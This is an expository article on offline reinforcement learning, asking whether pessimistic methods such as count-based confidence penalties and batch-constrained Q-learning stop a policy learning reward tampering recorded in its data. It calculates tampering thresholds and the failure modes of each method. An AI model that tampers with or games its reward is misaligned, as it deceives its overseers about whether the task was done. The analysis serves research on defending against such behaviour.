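# Does pessimistic offline reinforcement learning keep a policy from learning reward tampering recorded in its data?

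## Reward tampering in logged data and what an offline learner does with it

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a fixed log of past decisions, without trying any actions itself. The log might hold the treatment histories of hospital patients, half a million attempts by robot arms to pick things up, or the work of earlier software agents. Each entry gives the situation, the action and a reward, which is a number representing how well the action went. The program uses these entries to find a way of acting that should collect more reward than the logged decisions did.

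Offline reinforcement learning depends on the logged rewards being correct. If some of the agents that produced the log tampered with their own rewards, the log contains falsely high rewards, and a policy trained on them may well learn to tamper too, even though it has never done so before. Most modern offline methods avoid actions that the log covers thinly, for reasons unrelated to tampering, so they may also avoid tampering when only a few records contain it. How far this protects the policy can mostly be calculated, once a few terms are defined.

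### Learning from a log

In reinforcement learning, an agent in some *state* takes an *action*, receives a reward and arrives in a next state. The state, action, reward and next state make up one *transition*. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, usually in the form of a probability for each action in each state. In online training, the agent repeatedly acts and learns from the result. In the offline problem, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) define it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the algorithm must find the best policy it can from a fixed set of transitions, and that policy is used in the real environment only after training ends. The policy that produced the logged data is called the *behaviour policy*. Nobody needs to know what it was, and it can be a mixture, as when a company pools the records of a dozen different agents.

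*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives the usual reason for accepting this limitation. When patients, customers or students are part of the environment, accurate simulators are hard to build, and a half-trained algorithm that experiments on these people can harm them, whereas logging normal operations doesn't change existing decisions.

Many offline methods work by estimating a *value function*, written Q(s,a). This is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows a given policy from then on, with later rewards counting for less by a discount factor γ at each step. Given a good estimate of Q, acting well is easy: in each state, pick the action with the highest value. Q-learning, the classic algorithm of this family, estimates Q for the best available policy by repeating one small operation, the *Bellman backup*:

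$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The learner takes a transition from the log, adds its reward r to the discounted value of the best action a' in the next state s', and moves the estimate for (s,a) towards that sum. After enough passes, a reward at the end of a long task raises the value of the steps that led to it. The r in the formula is the number in the log, the *logged reward*, and it is the calculation's only source of information about reward.

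A log's *support* is the set of state-action pairs that occur in it at least once, and its *coverage* is how densely they occur. An action with three records among ten thousand is in the support but has poor coverage.

### Why plain Q-learning overvalues actions nobody tried

The problem comes from the max, which ranges over every action available in s', including actions that the log never records there. The algorithm has no reward to learn from for those actions, so the neural network extrapolates their values from actions that look similar. These estimates can be too high or too low, but taking the maximum discards the underestimates. Suppose honest work, the logged action, is worth 0.6, and ten untried actions are each worth 0.5 but have estimates scattered from 0.2 to 0.8. The max selects the 0.8 estimate, which belongs to an action worse than the logged one. The next backup passes this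 inflated value to the preceding states, inflating their values too.

Online training corrects this overestimate because the agent tries the action, gets 0.5, and lowers its estimate. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the problem *extrapolation error* and pointed out that a learner with a fixed log never gets this correction. Their experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous movement. In one experiment, two DDPG agents learned simultaneously from the same transitions, but only one of them chose the actions. The other did much worse in every trial. In another, the learner received a million transitions from a trained expert. It soon began choosing actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged.

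Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment on a second simulated robot in which the policy's real return rises and then collapses as training continues, and enlarging the log does not generally prevent the collapse. Online practitioners stabilize value estimates by methods such as keeping two estimates or computing targets from a slowly changing copy of the network, but according to *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025), these reduce overestimation only slightly. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats the warning that policies from standard algorithms run on a fixed dataset "can fail catastrophically".

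Offline reinforcement learning handles uncertain value estimates with *pessimism*, which *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains as the reverse of a familiar online strategy. Online algorithms often add a bonus to uncertain estimates to encourage exploration. An offline learner cannot explore, so a pessimistic algorithm subtracts a penalty that grows with the uncertainty of the estimate for that state and action. Other methods achieve a similar effect by restricting what the policy may choose or by lowering value estimates. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists BCQ, BEAR, CQL, TD3+BC and IQL as the major algorithms for controlling actions outside the log, and these include examples of both approaches. In the broad sense, pessimism means lowering the estimated value of poorly covered actions or forbidding them. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*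 notes the drawback that the policy also avoids thinly covered regions where the true value is high. Pessimism based on coverage therefore doesn't distinguish a rare but excellent action from rare reward tampering.

### Tampering with a reward and gaming one

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) defines *reward-function tampering* in terms of the process that produces a reward. This process usually includes a program, the implemented reward function, which takes in information about the state of the world and returns a number. The designers expect the number to match the *intended reward*, what they wanted to encourage, as long as certain conditions hold, such as the agent not interfering with the program's code or the human feedback that trains it. An agent that breaks such conditions commits reward-function tampering.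 In the paper's running example, a small grid world, the agent should bring diamonds to a goal area and keep rocks out. Two squares hold the parameters that set how much a rock and a diamond count, and stepping on a square flips its parameter between −1 and +1. The best policy for an agent that maximises the reward it receives is to set both parameters to +1 and bring both rocks and diamonds to the goal area.

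*Input tampering* leaves the reward function intact and falsifies its inputs. In one hypothetical case, a self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. In a grid-world version, the agent adds fake diamonds to its own field of view. Reward tampering in general is any action that changes the process producing the reward (the function, its inputs, or the record of its output) instead of doing the task.

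In reward gaming, unlike tampering, the agent exploits a badly designed reward process without altering it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that lost every race but scored highly, without tampering with the score counter, by circling a small lagoon and hitting the same targets. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) traces gaming and tampering to two assumptions that can fail separately. Gaming happens when feedback is inaccurate from the start, and tampering happens when feedback is insecure, so that an accurate signal gets corrupted on its way to the agent.

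The line between reward tampering and reward gaming is not perfectly sharp. Everitt and colleagues (2021) treat input tampering as a special variety of gaming, and they concede that whether an agent has tampered with its reward function depends on which part of the environment one reads as the reward function. A description in states, actions and rewards alone doesn't settle this, which is awkward for offline learning because a log contains nothing else. A *tampering transition*, one whose reward somebody raised by tampering, has the same four fields as every other transition and no flag to identify it.

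The difference between gaming and tampering hardly affects what a learner computes, because both produce a high logged reward where the intended reward is low. The 2017 paper groups sensor faults, gamed scores and hijacked reward channels together as the *corrupted-reward problem*, which is to optimise the true reward even though the reward data may be corrupt. Each state has a true reward and an observed reward, and a corruption function maps the first to the second. In the paper's example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The corruption function maps every true reward in the shower to 1, the maximum, but may leave rewards unchanged everywhere else.

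This kind of error is much worse than noise. A noisy sensor is right on average, so more readings help. The shower sensor gives 1 on every visit, so averaging doesn't lower the estimate. Visiting other states doesn't expose the error either, because in ordinary reinforcement learning an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state.

Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that, without some assumption about what corruption can look like, every policy's worst-case shortfall in true reward is at least half that of the worst policy possible. For example, a robot that suspects the reward it gets in the shower is corrupt could bake cakes instead, but for all it knows the reward for cakes is the corrupt one. They also considered an agent that knows rewards may be corrupt and uses Bayesian reasoning to try to maximise the true reward. Even with a limit on the number of corrupt states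 and an easy environment, this agent in some cases ends up with nearly the worst possible loss, the same as an agent that simply maximises the reward it observes.

Pessimistic offline methods favour actions with dense coverage in the data over actions with thin coverage. Nobody designed this preference with corruption in mind, and it doesn't depend on whether the recorded rewards are true, but it does steer the policy away from tampering where tampering is rare.

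### How a policy that never tampered learns to tamper

An offline learner takes no actions during training, so it cannot reach its reward channel then. Kumar and colleagues note that opportunities to tamper may be absent or severely limited when an agent learns only from data collected beforehand. But they add that realistic deployments will probably alternate between collecting data and learning from it, which brings the opportunities back. Everitt and colleagues, whose 2021 analysis concerns agents that learn while they act, expected many of their results to carry over to offline training in some form and left the details for further work.

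The log may already contain tampering. Q-learning is *off-policy*, which Fujimoto and colleagues explain as meaning that its target can be computed without considering "how the experience was generated". The backup uses only a state, an action, a reward and a next state, so it is the same whether the action came from a human operator, a random number generator or an agent that had just overwritten its own score. If the log holds a transition where tampering earned 1.0, the backup moves the value of tampering towards 1.0 plus whatever the next state is worth. The new policy chooses the action with the highest value, so it tampers the first time it gets the chance.

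An offline learner doesn't need to explore to discover tampering, because the data already records tampering that an earlier agent stumbled on, along with the reward it received. An agent that learns by exploring may need luck to find a way to tamper. In REALab, a simulated 3D world that stores the reward as the distance between two movable blocks, Kumar and colleagues had to tune how far the blocks were from the apples the agent was supposed to collect. When the blocks were too far away, agents did not explore enough to discover that moving them changed the reward.

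The high value learned for tampering is a correct estimate of the logged reward and is wrong only about the intended one, so it is not an extrapolation error. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that Q-learning on a fixed log converges to the optimal values for the environment that the log defines, in which each action leads where the records show it leading. In that environment, tampering yields a reward of 1.0. New experience would correct an extrapolation error, which is the problem pessimism was designed for, because the agent would try the overvalued action, receive less reward than estimated, and lower its value. If the agent tried tampering, it would receive 1.0 again, which would confirm the estimate.

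### Ten thousand decisions in one state

A small example lets us compare methods on equal terms. A log holds 10,000 decisions, all made in the same state. In each, the agent either did honest work or tampered with its reward, and then the episode ended. Because nothing follows the decision, the discount factor has no effect, and the plain estimate of Q for each action is the average of its logged rewards.

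| Action | Logged reward, first version | Logged reward, second version | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Tampering | 1.0 | 100 | 0 |

The *value gap* is the logged value of tampering minus the logged value of honest work. It is 0.4 in the first version and 99.4 in the second. Ideally, the learned policy works honestly every time and earns 0.6.

The quantity to vary is the *tampering share*, the fraction of logged decisions in this state that are tampering. It can differ greatly from the fraction in the whole log. If these 10,000 decisions belong to a log of a million, and 500 of them are the only tampering in the log, the share in this state, where it matters, is 5 per cent. An auditor who counts over the whole log finds 0.05 per cent.

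Plain Q-learning marks one end of the range. With a separate table entry for each action, a single tampering record is enough. The value of tampering is 1.0, the value of honest work is 0.6, and the 9,999 honest records carry no weight against the one, since they only make the 0.6 more certain. The policy tampers every time and earns an intended reward of 0, while its own estimate promises 1.0, or 100 in the second version. (A neural network might blur a lone record into its neighbours, so in practice the threshold could be somewhat higher than one.)

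Straightforward imitation is at the other extreme, since it copies the log's action frequencies and ignores rewards. With 100 tampering records, the imitator tampers in 1 per cent of its decisions and earns an average intended reward of 0.594, whatever reward the log records for tampering. It does this well here only because the behaviour policy was already nearly ideal. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* notes that imitation often cannot improve on the policy it copies, and that improvement is the usual reason for applying reinforcement learning to a log.

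Pessimistic methods fall somewhere between these two. Where they fall depends on how large the share of tampering in the data must be before the learned policy tampers, and on whether that threshold changes when the false reward rises from 1.0 to 100.

The second question matters because an agent that can write its own reward may set it well above 1.0. In REALab, the reward from carrying the blocks around was much larger than any available from apples, and the agent that learned from its immediate reward ignored the apples. If a method's protection weakens as the false reward grows, even a very small number of tampering records with large rewards can be enough to spoil the policy.

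## Penalties based on how often an action was logged

The most direct way to distrust thin coverage is to count. For each action, the learner averages the logged rewards, subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the number of records grows, and picks the action with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(a) = \hat r(a) - \frac{b}{\sqrt{n(a)}}$$

Here r̂(a) is the average logged reward of action a, n(a) is the number of times a was logged, and b is a constant that the designer chooses. The square root appears because the error in an average of n independent noisy readings shrinks roughly as 1/√n. If b is large enough, the action's true average reward is very probably above its score. The score is then a *lower confidence bound*, so the rule is called the lower-confidence-bound (LCB) rule.

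### What the rule guarantees

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, start from a case where choosing the action with the highest average logged reward fails. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so its true average is only 0.25, but the log contains a single record of it, which happens to show a 1. The learner therefore picks the second action, even though it is worse, however many records it has of the first.

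For A possible actions and rewards between 0 and 1, b = √(½ log(2A/δ)), where δ is a small failure probability that the designer accepts. With two actions and δ = 1/10,000, b is about 2.3. The lucky action then scores 1 − 2.3 = −1.3, which is lower than the other action's score.

Their guarantee needs the log to cover the best policy, but no other. They measure this coverage with a coefficient C\*, the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often the best policy would be there and how often the log is. With a single state, C\* is 1 divided by the best action's share of the log, so a share of 80 per cent gives 1.25. This condition, *single-policy concentrability*, is much weaker than the all-policy coverage that Jiang and Xie say guarantees without pessimism require. If the log holds N records, and N is at least 8C\* log(1/δ), then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the chosen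 action falls short of the best one by at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{C^{*}\log(2A/\delta)}{N}}$$

For 10,000 records, nearly all of the best action, this comes to 0.065.

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) give a short version of the proof in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. It assumes that every action's true average lies within one penalty of its logged average. The best action's true average then exceeds its score by at most twice its penalty. The action that the rule picks has a score at least as high, and its true average is no lower than its score. So the loss is at most twice the penalty on the best action, whatever the penalties on the other actions. The assumption holds with high probability when logged averages differ from true ones only by chance.

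### Five tampering records or six

In the 10,000-decision example, the logged reward is 0.6 for honest work and 1.0 for tampering. With b = 1, the penalty lowers the score for honest work by about 0.01, to 0.59. With five tampering records, tampering scores 1 − 1/√5 = 0.553, so the policy works honestly. With six, tampering scores 0.592 and the policy tampers every time. With b = 3, the policy starts tampering at 49 records.

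The threshold follows from comparing the two scores. Write k for the number of tampering records, h for the number of honest ones and Δ for the value gap, here 0.4. Tampering wins when b/√k < Δ + b/√h, which rearranges to

$$k > \left(\frac{b}{\Delta + b/\sqrt{h}}\right)^{2}$$

In a reasonably large log, b/√h is small compared with the gap Δ, so the threshold is close to (b/Δ)². This threshold is a number of records, and it barely depends on what share of the log is tampering.

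| Decisions in the log | Records needed, b = 1 | Tampering share | Records needed, b = 3 | Tampering share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 4% | 17 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 6 | 0.06% | 49 | 0.49% |
| 1,000,000 | 7 | 0.0007% | 56 | 0.0056% |

So seven records of tampering are enough for the policy to learn it at b = 1, and 57 at b = 3, however much honest data the log contains. Collecting more data in the usual way makes the problem worse, because if the agents that produce the log tamper once in ten thousand decisions, the number of tampering records eventually passes any fixed threshold.

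The theory does not settle the value of b either. Under the formula of Rashidinejad and colleagues, the switch comes at 30 records. Chen and colleagues, who allow for noisier rewards, use a penalty about twice as large, which moves the switch to 113. For logs with several states, the proof in the 2021 paper has a factor of 2,000 under the square root. Applied to this log, that makes b about 146, and tampering then needs roughly 4,050 of the 10,000 records. With a penalty this large, b/√h is no longer negligible and the share of tampering records does matter, but more honest data still weakens the protection. In a log of a million decisions, a share of 7 per cent is enough.

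### When the false reward is 100

In the second version of the example, the logged reward for tampering is 100. With a single record, tampering scores 100 − b, while honest work scores about 0.6 − 0.01b. Tampering scores lower than honest work only if b exceeds about 100.4. But a value that large also lowers the score of honest work by about 1.0, from 0.6 to about −0.4, even though honest work has 9,999 records.

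Honest work still scores slightly higher, but a rule with b near 100 is no longer much use for other choices. Suppose a state has two honest actions, one worth 0.9 with 2,000 records and one worth 0.6 with 8,000. At b = 101 the better action scores −1.36 and the worse one −0.53, so the policy picks the worse. Rashidinejad and colleagues explain that as the penalty grows, the rule ends up picking the most common action in the log. That works very well when the best action makes up more than half of the log and fails completely when it doesn't. They also prove that no choice of δ makes the rule optimal in both situations.

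The version for tasks of several steps has the same problem. Rashidinejad and colleagues subtract the penalty inside every Bellman backup, so an uncertain step also lowers the value of the steps that lead to it, and they scale the penalty to the largest value that any policy could have. A designer who took that scale from the log would see a reward of 100 and multiply b by 100, to about 230. Tampering would then need six records to outscore honest work, which would score −1.7. Chen and colleagues' algorithm keeps penalised values from falling below zero. At b = 101, tampering with one record and all the honest work would both have a value of exactly zero, so the learner would have no reason to prefer either.

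A simpler defence is to clip every reward above 1 to 1, which enforces the guarantees' assumption that rewards lie between 0 and 1. This turns the second version of the example back into the first. Clipping doesn't help if the agent tampers by giving itself a plausible reward of 1.0.

### Uncertainty shrinks and bias doesn't

The thresholds are low because the penalty allows only for noise, whereas tampering, like the short-circuited shower sensor, biases the logged reward. After a hundred records, the lucky action's average will be near 0.25, so its penalty can safely shrink. The penalty for tampering shrinks too, even though its average stays at 1.0 and the intended reward is 0. With b = 3, the penalty falls from 1.0 at nine records to 0.3 at a hundred and 0.03 at ten thousand, while the bias remains 1.0.

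At b = 2.3, tampering scores below zero with up to five tampering records, so its score is a lower bound on its intended reward, as the proof assumes. From the sixth record on, that assumption fails, and at 30 records the policy tampers. From about 265 records, the theorem guarantees with high probability that the policy tampers, because it ensures a policy close to the best well-covered one, measured by logged rather than intended reward, and with that many records the best well-covered policy is to tamper.

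In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) prove a related result for a wide class of pessimistic algorithms, including the several-step version of this rule. If the algorithm is pessimistic enough, the learned policy rarely leaves the support of the data and is nearly optimal for the logged reward among policies that stay inside it, even where that reward is wrong. This kind of pessimism gives no lasting protection from tampering recorded in the log, though it does keep a learner away from tampering that the log doesn't contain.

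More refined measures of uncertainty don't fix this, and some make it worse. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a penalty based on the variance of an action's outcomes, which reduces the data needed when outcomes are steady. A similar penalty based on the variance of rewards would favour tampering, because a reward that is always 1.0 has no variance, while rewards for honest work usually vary.

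Other methods measure uncertainty by how much several models disagree. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained groups of five reward models, which are networks that predict how human raters would score a language model's output. They combined the five scores in several ways, including subtracting a penalty where the models disagreed. The groups did better than single models, especially when their members had been trained differently from the earliest stage onward. But they didn't stop assistants trained for helpfulness from overusing formulaic answer formats, because all five models rewarded those formats. A tampering record would presumably have the same effect, since five models fitted to a log that records a reward of 1.0 for tampering would all learn to predict 1.0.

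The term "reward hacking" is sometimes used for errors that arise by chance, which differ from tampering. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) prove that a single record of a poor choice can mislead many methods for training language models on human preferences. They call this reward hacking and recommend pessimism. In their setting, the record misleads because a rater who usually prefers the better answer happened to prefer the worse one, and more ratings would correct the error. A result showing that pessimism prevents "reward hacking" may therefore not be evidence that it prevents a policy from learning to tamper.

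### A penalty that allows for corruption

A designer who knows how much bias to expect can add an allowance for it. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) considers an adversary who can rewrite a fraction ε of the log in any way. Even a small ε can be harmful, because the adversary can concentrate the changes on the least-logged action. In a log spread over 1,000 state-action pairs, at least one pair has no more than 0.1 per cent of the records, so with ε = 0.1 per cent the adversary can rewrite every record of that pair. Even with uniformly good coverage and unlimited data, the paper's guarantee leaves a gap proportional to ε between the learned policy and the optimal one.

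For logs with poor coverage, the penalty includes a new term. In the simplest case, ignoring constants, this term is √(ε/ν), where ν is the action's share of the log. Suppose six of 10,000 records show tampering and the designer correctly sets ε to that share, 0.0006. For tampering, ε and ν are equal, so the term is 1 and the score drops to 0 or below. For honest work, the term is about 0.02. Unlike b/√n, the term doesn't shrink as the log grows, provided the shares stay the same. It would keep rejecting tampering until tampering made up about a quarter of the log.

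But the designer has to know ε, or a close upper bound on it. Zhang and colleagues prove that, without full coverage, an algorithm that learns properly from clean data cannot also be robust to corruption unless it has this knowledge. Their argument uses a log much like the one here, in which a rare action has an average reward of 1 and a common action has 0.5. Either the rare action really is that good, or it is worth 0 and somebody changed its records. The log is identical in both cases. An algorithm whose errors vanish on clean data must pick the rare action, because the records may be clean, and it loses 0.5 if they were changed. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye and Yang, 2023) extends the approach to richer models, and its guarantee also assumes that the amount of corruption is known.

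### What the protection costs

The rule scores each action using only its average reward and its count, so no value of b can separate tampering from a legitimate action with the same average and count. If the example had a third action, a legitimate shortcut that really is worth 1.0 and that five of the logged agents found, it would score 0.553 at b = 1, the same as five tampering records. The policy would choose ordinary work at 0.6 instead. Any value of b that rejects 48 tampering records at 1.0 also rejects a genuine improvement of the same size that was logged 48 times or fewer. A policy trained on hospital records could reject a better treatment because only 40 patients have had it.

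Rejecting rarely logged actions with high rewards helps only if enough of those rewards are false, and the log doesn't show how many are. If a fraction q of such actions are tampering, picking one yields an intended reward of 1 − q on average, against a sure 0.6 from ordinary work, so rejecting them is better only if q is above 0.4. For agents with easy access to their own score, q might well be that high. For doctors trying a new drug it probably isn't, and the same penalty would mostly reject good treatments. The allowance for corruption can also reject good actions, and more data doesn't fix this, because any action whose share of the log is no larger than ε still loses at least 1.0.

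## Batch-constrained Q-learning: allowing only actions the log makes likely

A count-based penalty lowers the score of a rarely logged action, but a high enough reward can offset the penalty. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which Fujimoto and colleagues proposed to address extrapolation error, excludes such actions instead. It uses the log to estimate how likely the behaviour policy was to take each action in a given state, and separately estimates each action's value. The policy then takes the highest-valued of the likely actions.

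The simplest version, for problems small enough to store in a table, allows an action in a state only if the log contains that action there. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, when actions have fixed results, this version finds the best policy that uses only logged actions, because a single record is then enough to evaluate an action exactly. But it judges policies by logged reward, so one tampering record makes the policy tamper, just as in plain Q-learning. Any protection comes from the versions for larger problems, which use a neural network to estimate which actions are likely and can exclude rare ones.

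### A threshold on relative likelihood

Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, adapted BCQ to problems with a fixed list of actions, such as the buttons of a video game. A network trained to imitate the log gives each action a a probability G(a|s) in state s. An action is eligible only if its probability, divided by that of the likeliest action, exceeds a threshold τ:

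$$\frac{G(a\mid s)}{\max_{\hat a} G(\hat a\mid s)} > \tau$$

The method is ordinary Q-learning at τ = 0 and imitates the log at τ = 1. The paper uses 0.3, which is also the default in d3rlpy, an open-source library of offline methods.

With two actions and a tampering share p, the ratio for tampering is p/(1 − p), so tampering is eligible when p is above τ/(1 + τ), which is 23.1 per cent for τ = 0.3. In the 10,000-decision log, the policy works honestly every time and earns 0.6 with up to 2,307 tampering records, but with one more it tampers every time and earns nothing.

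This test doesn't use the logged reward, so the policy switches to tampering at the same share of the log whether the recorded reward for tampering is 1.0 or 100. More data doesn't change that share either. In a log of a million decisions, seven tampering records were enough to defeat the count-based rule at b = 1, but BCQ doesn't switch until there are 230,770. The same restriction applies to the max inside the Bellman backup, so the false reward of an ineligible action never raises the value of earlier steps. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this constraint "hard rather than soft", in contrast to penalties that grow smoothly with distance from the log.

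A hard constraint also fails abruptly. Suppose a company pools equal numbers of records from a dozen agents. If two of them always tamper in this state, tampering makes up 16.7 per cent of the recorded actions there and the learned policy never tampers, but adding a third raises the share to 25 per cent and the policy always tampers.

The 23.1 per cent threshold applies when honest work is a single action. If the honest records are spread evenly over m actions, the most likely action has a lower probability, and tampering becomes eligible at a share of τ/(m + τ). With ten equally common honest actions, that share is 2.9 per cent. Spreading out the tampering has the opposite effect. If 30 per cent of the records are tampering, split evenly among three methods, and the rest are a single honest action, each method is only 0.14 times as likely as the honest action (0.1/0.7), so the rule excludes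 all three.

This protection also excludes good actions that were logged much less often than the most common one. In the earlier state, one honest action is worth 0.9 and was logged 2,000 times, while another is worth 0.6 and was logged 8,000 times. The ratio of 0.25 is below BCQ's threshold, so BCQ picks the worse action, however certain the 0.9 estimate is. A count-based penalty with b = 3 would have chosen the better one.

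The Atari experiments in the 2019 benchmark show something similar. The log for each of nine games held 10 million transitions from one partly trained agent, which chose up to a fifth of its actions at random. Fujimoto and colleagues found that BCQ beat every other offline method they tested in all nine games, but in most of them it only matched the logged agent with its random actions removed. They describe this as closer to "robust imitation" than to real offline learning. The threshold probably explains much of this result. Even in a game with two buttons, the agent would press the one it didn't prefer at most 10 per cent of the time, or 0.11 times as often as the other, so with an accurate behaviour model the threshold would exclude every purely random action. It would also exclude tampering that an agent did only by chance while exploring, but not tampering that the agent went on to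 repeat.

### Sampling a few candidates

A robot's motors accept a continuous range of settings, so nobody can list the actions and compare their probabilities. The original BCQ draws a sample instead. Its generative model is a *variational auto-encoder* (VAE), a network that learns to compress logged actions into a few numbers and reconstruct them. Given a state and some random numbers, the trained VAE produces an action of the kind the log contains there. Each training update then goes as follows:

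1. The VAE proposes n candidate actions for the next state.
2. A second network, the *perturbation network*, adjusts each candidate within a small range to raise its estimated value.
3. Two Q-networks value each candidate, and the algorithm combines their estimates with a weight of 0.75 on the lower and 0.25 on the higher.
4. The highest combined value goes into the Bellman backup.

When the trained policy acts, it again draws n candidate actions, adjusts them and takes the one with the highest estimated value. The weighting in step 3 penalises disagreement between the two Q-networks, and this does as little to prevent tampering as the other disagreement penalties do.

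This version has no threshold. Tampering can appear among the candidates at any share above zero, and whenever it appears, Q picks it. If the generative model reproduces the log's frequencies exactly and the perturbation network changes nothing important, the probability of tampering in one decision is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With p = 1 per cent and ten candidates, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent. A single candidate would give 1 per cent, the same as imitation. When p is small, drawing n candidates multiplies the imitator's rate of tampering by nearly n. The table shows how often the policy tampers, with the discrete version for comparison.

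| Tampering share | Discrete, threshold 0.3 | 10 candidates | 100 candidates | 400 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 0% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 98.2% |
| 5% | 0% | 40.1% | 99.4% | 100% |
| 20% | 0% | 89.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 100% | 94.4% | 100% | 100% |

These rates are per decision. If an agent gets 20 chances to tamper during a task, with a 1 per cent tampering share and ten candidates each time, the probability that it tampers at least once is 87 per cent.

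The number of candidates therefore matters a lot, and it varies between implementations. In the original paper, Fujimoto and colleagues draw ten candidates during both training and acting. The Tianshou library also draws ten for the training targets but defaults to 100 when the policy acts, which raises the rate at a 1 per cent share from 9.6 to 63.4 per cent. The default in d3rlpy is also 100. Someone who reads the paper and then runs a library with its default settings may have much less protection than they think.

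Designers have some reason to draw more candidate actions. *EMaQ* (Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu, 2020) studies a simplified BCQ without the perturbation network. It proves that with one candidate the method learns the value of the behaviour policy, that more candidates never make the policy worse, and that in the limit the method reaches the best policy within the support. These results measure policies by logged reward, so when the log contains tampering that earned high reward, drawing more candidates moves the policy towards tampering. A designer who chose n, the number of candidates, by testing which value scored best under the tampered reward process would end up with a large n.

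Large samples aren't always needed for good performance, though. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried between 5 and 400 candidates on standard simulated robots, and in almost every setting five were enough to improve clearly on the behaviour policy. With five candidates and a 1 per cent share of tampering actions, the policy would tamper in 4.9 per cent of decisions. But in two tasks of steering a four-legged robot through a maze, the best settings were 50 and 100 candidates.

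The size of the false reward affects which states the policy goes to, though not how often tampering appears among the candidates. Suppose an earlier decision leads either to the state in the example, with a 1 per cent tampering share, or to another state where honest work pays 1.0. With ten candidates, repeated backups value the first state at 0.6 plus 9.6 per cent of the difference between tampering's reward and 0.6. If tampering pays 1.0, the first state is worth 0.64, and the policy chooses the other one. If tampering pays 100, the first state is worth 10.1, and the policy chooses it, even though it will do honest work there nine times out of ten. In the discrete version the first state would still be worth 0.6, because the backup ignores the ineligible action.

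The perturbation network can also introduce tampering. In d3rlpy it can shift an action by up to 0.05 by default. If honest motor settings cluster around 0.30 and tampering begins at 0.34, this shift can turn an honest candidate into tampering, and training pushes the network towards whatever shift raises the value. The policy could then tamper far more often than the formula predicts. Designers may lose little by removing the network, since *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) reports that doing so is often beneficial.

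### Errors in the behaviour model

Both versions rely on an estimate of what the logged agents did, and near the threshold a small error in that estimate can determine whether the policy tampers. If the true share of tampering is 22 per cent and the network estimates 24, the policy goes from never tampering to always tampering.

Part of the error comes from how the behaviour model is trained. Fujimoto and colleagues add a penalty of 0.01x² on the discrete model's raw outputs x, which are then converted into probabilities. The penalty pulls the probabilities closer together, so the model overstates how likely rare actions are. If the network could otherwise fit the two-action state perfectly, and the penalty is summed over both outputs, the frequency at which the rarer action becomes allowed falls from 23.1 to 21.9 per cent.

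In a small log, chance can also make tampering eligible. If agents tamper 20 per cent of the time, a log of 100 decisions has about a 19 per cent chance of containing the 24 or more tampering records needed. In a log of 10,000 decisions, the share of tampering records is practically never high enough.

A network can also fail to distinguish similar states. Suppose the log holds 10,000 decisions in each of two such states, and tampering makes up 5 per cent of them in one state and 45 per cent in the other. A network that can't tell the states apart will estimate 25 per cent for both, and the policy will tamper in both. The same error can help prevent tampering, by averaging a state where it is frequent with many clean ones, but this effect isn't reliable.

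The table's rates for the sampling version assume an accurate generative model, and VAEs are often not very accurate. Ghasemipour and colleagues note that random draws from a VAE tend to cover its training data poorly. They replaced the VAE with a model that generates an action one component at a time, and their method did much better. The two models had performed almost identically as plain imitators, so measuring an imitator's performance wouldn't have revealed the difference. A VAE might never generate rare tampering actions, in which case a better generative model would make them available to the policy again.

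The behaviour model can be trained on data other than the log. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) trains a dialogue system on a fairly small log of human conversations, and draws its candidates from a model trained on a larger set of related data. If that other data contained no tampering, how often tampering appears in the log would no longer determine which actions the policy may take. This seems promising where clean data exists, though it would also exclude any good action that only the logged agents had discovered.

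### Why the share in the current state is the one that counts

BCQ compares actions within each state, so whether it excludes tampering in a state depends on tampering's share of the logged decisions there. With a threshold of 0.3 and two actions per state, the policy never tampers if tampering makes up 20 per cent of the decisions in every state. But if 2,308 of the 10,000 decisions in one state are tampering, the policy tampers in that state, however much clean data the log holds for other states. No threshold excludes tampering in a state where it is the most common action.

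The comparison within a state also doesn't account for how many records the state has. One tampering record and three honest ones give a ratio of 0.33, which passes. So a single tampering record is enough in any state that appears four times or fewer in the log, and most states in a large problem may be that rare. A network that generalises from similar states will be less sensitive to a single record, which could help or hurt.

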